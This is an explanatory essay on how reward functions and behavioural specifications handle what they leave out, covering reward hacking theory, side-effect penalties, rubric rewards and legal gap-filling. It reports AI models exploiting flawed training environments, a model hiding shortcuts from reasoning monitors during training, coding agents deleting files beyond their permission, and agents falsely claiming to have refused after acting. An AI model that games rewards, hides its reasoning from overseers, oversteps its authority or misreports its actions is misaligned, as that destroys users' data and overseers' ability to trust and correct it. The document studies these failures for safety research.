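They also prove that an incomplete proxy can be safe for a while. Small improvements in the proxy also improve the true value if the proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most and the robot never sacrifices anything without a gain. In the clinic, this would mean rewarding hours with patients when a is 1 and stopping before it passes 5. Holding the omitted attributes constant would also prevent the loss, which is the idea behind penalties for side effects.

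### Omission as ties between policies

The clinic's reward fails because it ranks some choices in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a general definition. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions, with averages J₁ and J₂, are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

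J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If one function is the true reward and the other the proxy, this means that some improvement in the proxy lowers the true reward. A proxy is a *simplification* of the true reward if it never reverses a ranking, keeps every existing tie, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. An omission would be harmless if it only created ties, because the proxy would then rank choices correctly whenever it ranked one above another.

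Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, and the designer leaves the kitchen out of the proxy reward. Any two choices that differ only in the kitchen now score the same. For example, cleaning the attic scores 4 points whether or not the robot also cleans the kitchen, although cleaning both is better. All other pairs stay in the right order, because the kitchen is worth less than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores. If the designer leaves out the attic instead, the proxy gives 3 points for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and none for cleaning the attic, although the attic is worth more than the other two together. In these examples, an omission is safe if the omitted rooms are worth less in total than the smallest gap between the remaining scores.

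Even the first omission becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might always clean the bedroom, while another cleans it 90% of the time but also always cleans the kitchen.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy without the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the bedroom | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clean the bedroom 90% of the time, and always the kitchen | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The proxy now gives the worse policy the higher score. A random policy can give up a tiny amount of a named feature, so no omitted feature is too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, any pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank every policy identically or one is constant. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help. With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable pair besides these two exceptions, but the designer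 still has to find it.

This standard is demanding because a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the practical conclusion. They cite an experiment in which other researchers built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

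*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition that compares the result of training with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy produces a policy worse than the base policy. A clinic that started with one hour of patient time would be better off anywhere between 1 and 9 hours, so hacking would begin only above 9. Under the stricter definition, the problem begins as soon as patient time passes 5 hours, because any further gain in the proxy lowers the true value.

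### Does a trained model maximize its reward?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot gets as close as it can to the highest proxy score. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed this picture of trained systems in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. A system trained this way need not want reward or look for ways to get more, and reward cannot strengthen an action the system never tries. A weight of zero then means only that training exerts no direct pressure on a feature. How the model treats that feature may depend on what it learned before.

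This matters a great deal for language models, which have read about vases and their owners long before anyone rewards them for anything. A common training method makes the influence of earlier learning explicit by penalizing the model for departing from its starting policy. If π₀(x) is the starting probability of action x, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

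π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

Suppose a model controls the robot with the box and, before training, walks around the vase 99% of the time. Breaking the vase earns 0.03 more points. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of breaking it by e^0.3, or 1.35, so the model still breaks it only about 1.3% of the time. With β = 0.005, training multiplies the odds by e^6, or about 403, and the model breaks the vase 80% of the time. Prior knowledge protects the vase even though the reward omits it, but enough optimization overcomes that protection. If breaking the vase earned nothing extra, its probability would stay at 1% for any β.

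Turner's objection therefore counts more against the prediction of unlimited loss than against hackability. Hackability requires only that some increase in the proxy could come with a decrease in the true reward, not that anyone reaches the maximum.

Recent evidence is mixed. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from a Google DeepMind safety team, traces the safety properties of the company's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. This supports Turner's view that much of a model's behavior comes from sources other than reward. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This might also support Turner's view, but better rewards could produce the same improvement.

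Other findings suggest that reward can weaken what a model learned earlier. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes environments with exploitable flaws, and models began exploiting them unprompted in nearly all of these environments. In some cases, a model found an exploit by chance, was rewarded for it and then used it more and more. This is the mechanism Turner described, and it led to the behavior that the simpler picture predicts. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tracked a model during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. When hints about what would earn reward conflicted with direct instructions, the model increasingly favored the hints. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the objection, in which trained models pay no attention to reward, but it comes from one artificial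 environment.

### Training on written reasoning

A model's existing habit changed during a training run at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for improper shortcuts. In this run, the training also acted directly on the written reasoning, so the model could learn to change it.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen the 61% drop as a success.

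A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, and mentioning it in the reasoning costs 2.

| Behavior | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take no shortcut | 0 |
| Take a shortcut and mention it | −1 |
| Take a shortcut silently | +1 |

Such a penalty applies only to shortcuts that the model writes about, though its designer might intend it to make honest work more attractive than cheating. The way to avoid the penalty that earns the most reward is to take shortcuts without mentioning them. The model would have no reason to do this if unmentioned shortcuts earned no reward.

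At the start of the run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts. This openness was a habit from earlier training, as we would expect from Turner's account. The pressure on the reasoning then weakened the habit, though the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that this pressure caused the decline. The run was small and contributed to no production model, so the figures show that the effect exists but are weak evidence of its size elsewhere.

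### What rubrics leave out

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model for a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Medical advice has no such test, so developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for a particular question. A second model, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

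A rubric for a question about headaches might give points for naming common causes and for saying when to see a doctor. If no criterion covers false statements about dosage, a response loses no points for making them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens to qualities that rubrics leave out or barely cover. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on thousands of medical and scientific questions, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. The strong verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria.

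Comparing two verifiers makes it possible to separate two kinds of failure. One is a mistake in applying the rubric, where the verifier gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. With the weak verifier, this became more common during training. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so better verification removed much of this problem.

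The strong verifier did not prevent the second kind of failure, in which the verifier applies the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of judges compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with this verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

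| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics' contents suggest an explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking that statements were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers grew much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

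Reiter introduced the closed-world assumption because negative statements far outnumber positive ones, and rubric writers face the same difficulty. They can easily list six facts that a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead. By default, a rubric doesn't penalize faults it leaves out, which is wrong for almost every fault.

The pattern also resembles the clinic case. Covering another point usually takes more words, so completeness competes directly with conciseness, which fell the most. An answer can in principle be both complete and factually correct, but a small model that has to make more claims will probably get more of them wrong.

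The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because the judges were themselves language models and may share blind spots with the verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each condition, and they describe the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline in quality as a correlation. Adding criteria for the missing faults and training again would test that link directly. Still, the original model also won more often in the other three main runs when the judges didn't use the rubric. The science model with the strong verifier came closest, winning 37.6% of the comparisons on overall quality.

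*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that when a model is trained on rubric rewards, the quality of its answers to questions unlike those used in training rises and then falls, as the clinic's true value does. It hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never optimizes a fixed rubric. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria that were missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Revising during training can catch faults that appear only once the model has begun to optimize the rubric, when its answers start to differ from those the rubric's author had in mind.

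## Can a reward be designed so that omission does not mean indifference?

Developers who repair a rubric can add criteria only for faults someone has noticed. Some researchers have instead tried to change what a reward function implies about everything it leaves out. A designer can assume that omitted features should stay as they are, or that their value is still unknown, rather than giving them a weight of zero.

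### Penalizing change

The first of these defaults adds a penalty to the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a chosen baseline, and β sets how much weight that difference gets. The designer doesn't have to mention vases, because breaking one counts as a change like any other.

Sometimes we want the robot to change things, though. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Under the penalty, the robot treats eggs differently from vases only because breaking eggs earns it more. In the previous section, breaking the vase saved the robot 0.03 points. If an omelette is worth 10 points, any penalty between 0.03 and 10 will protect the vase and still allow the omelette. This works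 as long as wanted changes earn much more than unwanted ones.

The simplest choice for d is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes a return impossible, so breaking another ninety-nine would cost nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d(x, b) = average over all states y of max(R(b, y) − R(x, y), 0)

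The current state is x, the baseline is b, and R(x, y) is how easily the agent can get from x to y. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a room has two vases and nothing else can change, which gives four possible states. With both vases intact, the robot can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 0.75. Breaking the second vase therefore adds 0.25, half as much as breaking the first. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first would still add 0.5. The penalty counts every state equally, regardless of how much people value the vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with human feedback, but that would require some of the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

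The tests used *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside without trapping it. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe behavior to 1 for the desired behavior, agents scored 0 both without a penalty and with the simple measure, but close to 1 with relative reachability.

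### The choice of baseline

A penalty for change also needs a baseline to measure change against. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that each choice of baseline rests on its own assumption about how people have arranged the world.

| Baseline | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the world as the agent found it | People had already put things where they want them | A robot takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
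| Inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had never acted | People had already set the right processes in motion | A robot earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | People keep adjusting things as the agent acts | A robot driving on a winding road can spill coffee at no cost, because doing nothing would have meant a crash |

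The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty lasts as long as the vase does. The robot puts the vase back because breaking it ends the penalty. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot only once, when it moves the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues observed the first two failures in gridworlds, while the winding road is a thought experiment. In two tests, a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test, but relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. On the vase test, agents without a penalty scored 0.98, but the version of relative reachability that treats distant states as less reachable scored 0 with the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well on the sushi, vase and box tests.

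The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks at that step, and by the time the vase falls, the comparison world contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by simulating both worlds into the future, assuming the agent does nothing more. The agent then needs a model that predicts what will happen if it stops acting.

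### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method in *Conservative Agency*, measures change by how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing.

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

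total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose the agent could earn 10 from each of two auxiliary rewards if it did nothing. Breaking a vase leaves the first at 10 and lowers the second to 4. The penalty is 6, which becomes 6/20, or 0.3, after scaling.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the right goal. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They attribute this to many goals depending on the same things. A broken vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. Preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals therefore tends to preserve the ability to pursue the one the designers left out.

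The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. Otherwise, it wouldn't discourage an agent that is about to be shut down from disabling its off switch, which would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing increases also makes it harder for the agent to make desirable changes.

Turner and colleagues ran five gridworld tests. Each has one thing the agent should not do: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

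| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full method, with the stepwise baseline | None |
| Starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline | Vase |
| Penalty on decreases only | Off switch |
| No simulation of the future | Off switch |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, the same as the reward, and when λ was above 1 the agents never went to the goal.

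### Results in SafeLife

Gridworlds have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. It noted that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds that large and changeable.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests attainable utility preservation in a world with billions of states, where purely random goals would have been too hard to learn. The researchers instead trained a small network to compress the agent's view into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers scored side effects by how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward did not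 include.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% |

In the last task, the agent also earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty, but it earned less than that agent when there were more green cells. In the two harder static tasks, an agent simply penalized for any cell that differed from its starting value caused fewer side effects than one trained with the researchers' method, but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing whatever the agent did.

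When the researchers raised the penalty well above its normal strength, the agent stopped moving. Their scoring also relied on a default, the inaction baseline, because it compared the green cells with how they would have looked if the level had run without the agent. The green cells were the only item on its list.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A penalty for change makes an agent cautious about good changes as well as bad ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead leaves the value of an omitted feature open. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only in the environment the designer had in mind.

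They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in that environment. If v is the written reward and E the environment it was written for, the probability that the true weights are w is

P(w | v, E) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. The vector φ lists how much of each feature a robot following v would typically encounter in E, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written.

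In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice trains a robot on land with grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Since E contains no lava, the lava entry in φ is 0 for every reward Alice could have written. The weight w gives to lava is therefore multiplied by 0, both in the exponential and in Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the probability of each possible lava weight does not change.

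The robot's next move depends on how it plans. Suppose it loses 1 point per step and assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or +10. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while the detour takes six steps on dirt.

| Way of planning | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the written reward literally | −4 | −6 | Through the lava |
| Use the average lava weight | −4 | −6 | Through the lava |
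| Use the worst lava weight | −14 | −6 | Around it |

Uncertainty therefore protects the robot only if the robot also plans for the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead.

In the tests, 5% of the new terrain was lava, and robots using the method entered it less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as 50 numbers. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier first labeled every cell as grass, dirt or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The method also requires a prior that allows the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as color values, probably no simple weighting of them would express what Alice wanted.

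Inverse reward design helps only with features that were absent from the training environment. Krakovna and colleagues object that it assumes the written reward was correct in that environment. If the training room had contained a vase, and the robot had broken it while following the written reward, the formula would count this as evidence that Alice doesn't mind, because she supposedly had the vase in view when she wrote the reward and still left it out.

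### Preferences inferred from the state of the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) infers people's preferences from the current state of their environment. If a vase is still intact in a room where people walk every day, they have probably been avoiding it. By default, the method assumes that people have already arranged whatever the reward leaves out the way they like it.

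The robot considers different rewards θ that a person might have been pursuing before it arrived. It then asks how likely each one makes the state it now sees, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum, over all pasts that end in s₀, of p(past | θ)

It picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely and adds it to the written reward.

Suppose a careless owner breaks the vase on half of all trips across the room, a careful owner never does, and the two kinds of owner are equally common. If the vase is intact after one trip, the owner is twice as likely to be careful as careless. If it is still intact after five trips, the odds are 32 to 1. But if the owner's route never passes the vase, the odds stay even no matter how many trips the owner makes.

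In Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the robot avoided a vase near the person's usual path but broke one far from it. When the robot didn't know where the person had started, it avoided the distant vase too, because it had to consider pasts in which the person had walked by it.

The method can tell some wanted changes from unwanted ones, which a penalty for change can't do. In one test, a toy train stopped unless somebody replaced its battery, and the written reward didn't mention the train. Relative reachability, a penalty for change, counted using up a battery as damage, so the robot let the train stop. The robot using the inference method saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, and it delivered the next battery. In another test, the written reward was zero everywhere, and the robot began picking apples because there were already some in a basket. Shah and colleagues aren't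 sure this is desirable, since a robot might do a job it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

The assumption fails for things that people value but never arranged. We want oxygen in the atmosphere, but no one put it there, so a robot can't infer this preference from the state of the air. The experiments also gave the robot hand-written features and full knowledge of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxed these requirements by learning to simulate backward from the observed state. It recovered fairly good behavior in simulated robot bodies from a few such states, but concluded that this information can't completely replace a reward.

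### Aiming for less than the maximum

Another response is to leave the omitted features at zero weight and reduce the optimization pressure on them. A *satisficing* agent stops when its score is good enough. Aspiration-based designs similarly give an agent a target to hit instead of a quantity to maximize.

In the clinic from the previous section, the reward counts only hours with patients. A robot that aims to spend exactly 6 of the 10 hours with patients leaves 4 for sterilizing, and the true value is 3.18, close to the best possible 3.22. A target of 9.9 hours lowers the value to −0.01, and a target of "at least 6" allows the same result because 9.9 satisfies it. Somebody therefore has to choose a safe target without knowing what the reward omits.

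A modest target also doesn't protect the sterilizing. If the staff may leave hours unused, the robot can meet its target with 6 hours of patients and 0.001 hours of sterilizing, for a value of −5.12. The robot has no preference between this plan and others that meet the target.

*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with this by starting from behavior that people already trust. The agent might choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of what a person would do. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it is for a person. If people break the vase on 1% of trips, the robot breaks it on at most 10%. The method assumes that ordinary behavior rarely harms the things the reward omits. Krakovna and colleagues note that quantilization can help prevent side effects but provides no way to measure them.

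### Unrequested actions by language-model agents

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, already know a good deal about what people value. Recent work has mostly measured whether they keep to what the user asked for. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is an exception, and is close to the older methods. In it, Overman and Bayati penalized a model's choices in a text game when weaker models rated them very differently from the least harmful option. The penalty cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% at a similar reward, but someone still had to choose the baseline and the raters.

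*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. One request was to tidy a messy folder containing two pieces of trash, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

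Each request had two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. In a paired comparison, Claude Code went beyond its permission in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. The statement specifies how the agent should treat everything left unnamed, but users rarely write one.

The product's rules mattered even more than the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products, which are more permissive, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products.

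Asking first helps only if agents know when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of situations meant to differ in one respect, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. The models chose to go ahead less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, although some pairs also differed in other ways.

Removing the user's request for the action had a larger effect, between 78.3 and 100 points. When judging a proposed action, the models came close to treating anything the user hadn't requested as forbidden. The three people who labeled the same situations were less strict. In 8 of the 12 cases where the user had asked for something narrower, at least two of them would still have let the agent act.

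The models were less careful when they did the task themselves than when they judged a described action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its own attempts with a question. All ten models shifted in this direction. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but judgments about a described action can't replace a test of what an agent does. When Pochampally gave three of the models written rules, they applied the rules correctly at least 97% of the time, so the difficulty lies in situations that no rule covers.

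Pochampally also cites AuthorizationBench, a set of tasks based on real cases of overreach. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they asked first. The order of steps matters too. If a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat, the agent should check that a window seat is available before canceling. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took the irreversible step and only afterwards claimed to have refused.

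### What still has to be listed

All reward-design methods that measure change or uncertainty depend on a description of the world. If the description records only whether a vase is intact or broken, a scratched vase and a perfect one are the same state. Relative reachability then can't distinguish them, and neither can any auxiliary reward defined on those states, so generating more auxiliary rewards at random wouldn't help. An agent using inverse reward design can be uncertain about lava only if something in its input distinguishes lava from dirt. Fodor's fridgeon example raised the same difficulty for the frame problem. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes the lack of a side-effect measure that works across many settings as a major obstacle to studying side effects.

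Language models depend less on such a list when they act, but the tests of their behavior still use one. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action as an unauthorized one that changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, and they count a run as overeager only if it triggers a trap they have set. Over 10,000 runs, *SNARE* (2026) searches for new situations that provoke such behavior, but it builds them from 24 known types of overreach, so a harmful action of another type could go uncounted.

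*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) relies more on judgment. A model compares the record of an agent's work with the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would think they had authorized. It scores how far the agent exceeded that mandate and, separately, how serious the consequences were. Part of the assessment is whether such a user would be surprised or annoyed by the full set of changes. Nobody has to list the forbidden actions in advance, but the result depends on the judging model's idea of a reasonable user.

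## What does a behavioral specification mean where it says nothing?

If a reward function omits a feature, that feature gets a weight of zero, whatever the designers intended. But a behavioral specification is written in ordinary language, so the effect of an omission depends on the rule readers use to interpret gaps. If an office handbook has no rule on dogs, one employee may bring her dog, another may leave his at home, and a third may ask the manager, all without misreading the handbook.

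An AI agent usually acts under several such texts at once, and something can be missing from all of them. The model's developer writes a specification, the company that built the product may add its own rules, and the user gives instructions.

### Four ways to read a gap

Suppose a company tells an agent that can manage its cloud servers and storage to cut cloud costs by 20%. The agent saves 14% by switching off idle servers, then finds three-year-old backups that cost $400 a month to store. Neither the developer's specification nor the company's instructions mention backups. The backups may be abandoned, or they may be the only copy of records the company has to keep.

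| Rule for reading the gap | What the agent does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What is not forbidden is allowed | Deletes the backups | The company loses its only copy |
| What is not allowed is forbidden | Leaves them alone | The company keeps paying for useless data |
| Ask | Describes the backups and waits for an answer | Work stalls, and people who get too many questions approve them unread |
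| Infer what the authors or users would want | Perhaps moves them to cheaper storage | The guess is wrong |

The permissive and restrictive rules both rely on the closed-world assumption. The permissive rule treats the list of prohibitions as complete, while the restrictive rule treats the list of permissions as complete. The backups are on neither list, so the two rules lead to opposite conclusions about them.

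The restrictive rule is harder to apply than it looks because, as with Fodor's fridgeons, the result depends on the vocabulary used to describe actions. The company never mentioned idle servers either. If the agent needs permission only for the general kind of action, "cut costs" covers both the servers and the backups. If it needs permission for each particular action, the instruction covers nothing.

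Asking about the backups seems the obvious choice, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the company needs the backups, that losing them would then cost $500,000, and that answering a question takes $50 of someone's time.

| Action | Expected gain in the first year |
|---|---|
| Delete the backups | $4,800 − 2% of $500,000 = −$5,200 |
| Leave them alone | $0 |
| Ask, and delete them if told they are useless | 98% of $4,800 − $50 = $4,654 |
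| Move them to storage at a tenth of the price | $4,320 |

For temporary files that cost $12 a year, with a 0.1% chance of a $1,000 loss, deleting gains $11 on average and asking loses about $38. An agent that asks about everything would therefore waste a lot of its user's money. But the agent has to estimate the 2% and the 0.1% from what it knows about companies and backups, so even an agent whose rule is to ask must make inferences before it can tell which gaps are worth asking about. The table also shows that a reversible option can be worth nearly as much as an answer if nobody needs the backups urgently.

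### How courts read omissions

Courts have dealt with the same problem for centuries. One of their maxims, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, holds that naming one thing excludes others. Under this maxim, if the company had written, "You may delete log files, temporary files and test servers", deleting the backups would be forbidden, but if it had written only, "Do not delete the customer database", deleting them would be allowed.

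In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the US Supreme Court limited the maxim to lists whose items form an associated group, so that a missing item looks like a deliberate choice. Someone who lists three kinds of disposable data has probably thought about what is disposable and would have thought of backups, so leaving them out suggests that the agent should keep them. But a warning about one database doesn't suggest that the agent may delete everything else in the account, because the person who wrote it probably hasn't reviewed the rest and approved its deletion.

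Authors can also block the inference themselves. Some participants in the debate over the US Bill of Rights feared that a list of rights would imply that people had no others. The Ninth Amendment therefore states that listing certain rights does not deny the rest. This rules out one reading of the gap but doesn't identify the other rights.

Under a second maxim, the omitted-case rule, judges should not supply what a legislature left out. In *Iselin v. United States* (1926), the government wanted to tax a woman's sales of tickets for her box at the opera. Congress had taxed several kinds of ticket sale, but not hers. Justice Brandeis refused to extend the law, writing that "to supply omissions transcends the judicial function". He did not infer that Congress wanted such sales to go untaxed, because he thought it had probably overlooked them. He left the gap open, so the ordinary position applied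 and she owed no tax on the sales.

That rule works only if there is an ordinary position to return to. In English law, private citizens may generally do whatever no law forbids, while public bodies need legal authority for what they do. The backup agent seems closer to a public body, since it holds power over someone else's property. If so, the agent has no authority to destroy backups when its instruction doesn't mention them. The comparison is weaker when a model only answers a question, because it then exercises no power over anyone's property.

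Courts have sometimes filled a gap in a law by asking what the legislature would have wanted. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority refused to let him inherit, reasoning that the legislature could not have intended murderers to inherit from their victims and that nobody should profit from his own crime. A dissenting judge replied that the legislature had set the conditions for a valid will, and that the court had no power to add another. Most readers prefer the majority's result, but the dissent has a point that such exceptions are for the legislature to make.

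### Defaults that make people speak up

Contracts have gaps too, and courts fill them with default terms that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Courts usually try to choose the term that most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party dislikes, so that party has a reason to raise the subject. They called such terms *penalty defaults*.

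Their examples include a rule about missing quantities. American courts can supply a reasonable price when a contract for the sale of goods omits one, but they generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity, which amounts to a default quantity of zero. Hardly any parties intend a quantity of zero, but they can state the quantity they want much more easily than a court can work it out later.

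Another example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill had stopped because of a broken crankshaft, and the carrier taking the shaft away for replacement was late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, since carriers would not ordinarily expect a late shaft to stop a mill. A miller with a lot at stake therefore has a reason to tell the carrier in advance. The carrier can then take more care or charge more.

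Applied to the backups, the idea favors a default that an agent never permanently deletes data it didn't create. A company that wants old backups deleted can say so in one sentence. Under this default, an agent that must reach 20% can use the savings from the backups only by telling somebody about them. This matters because the company may know what the backups contain but have forgotten that they exist, while the agent has found them but can't judge their value.

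Penalty defaults work only on people who know about them. A miller who had never heard of the rule would stay silent and bear the loss. Many users of AI agents don't know the defaults either, and Qu and colleagues' experiments with coding agents, described in the previous section, showed that much can depend on a sentence about permission that users seldom write. A default that loses money slowly is safer for these users than one that destroys data, because they can still change their minds.

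### Incomplete contracts and AI

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a designer's reward to a contract. Economists have long studied why contracts leave things out, and reward designers face similar limits. People can't foresee every event, describing the ones they do foresee takes time, and a court can't enforce a term if nobody can check whether it was met.

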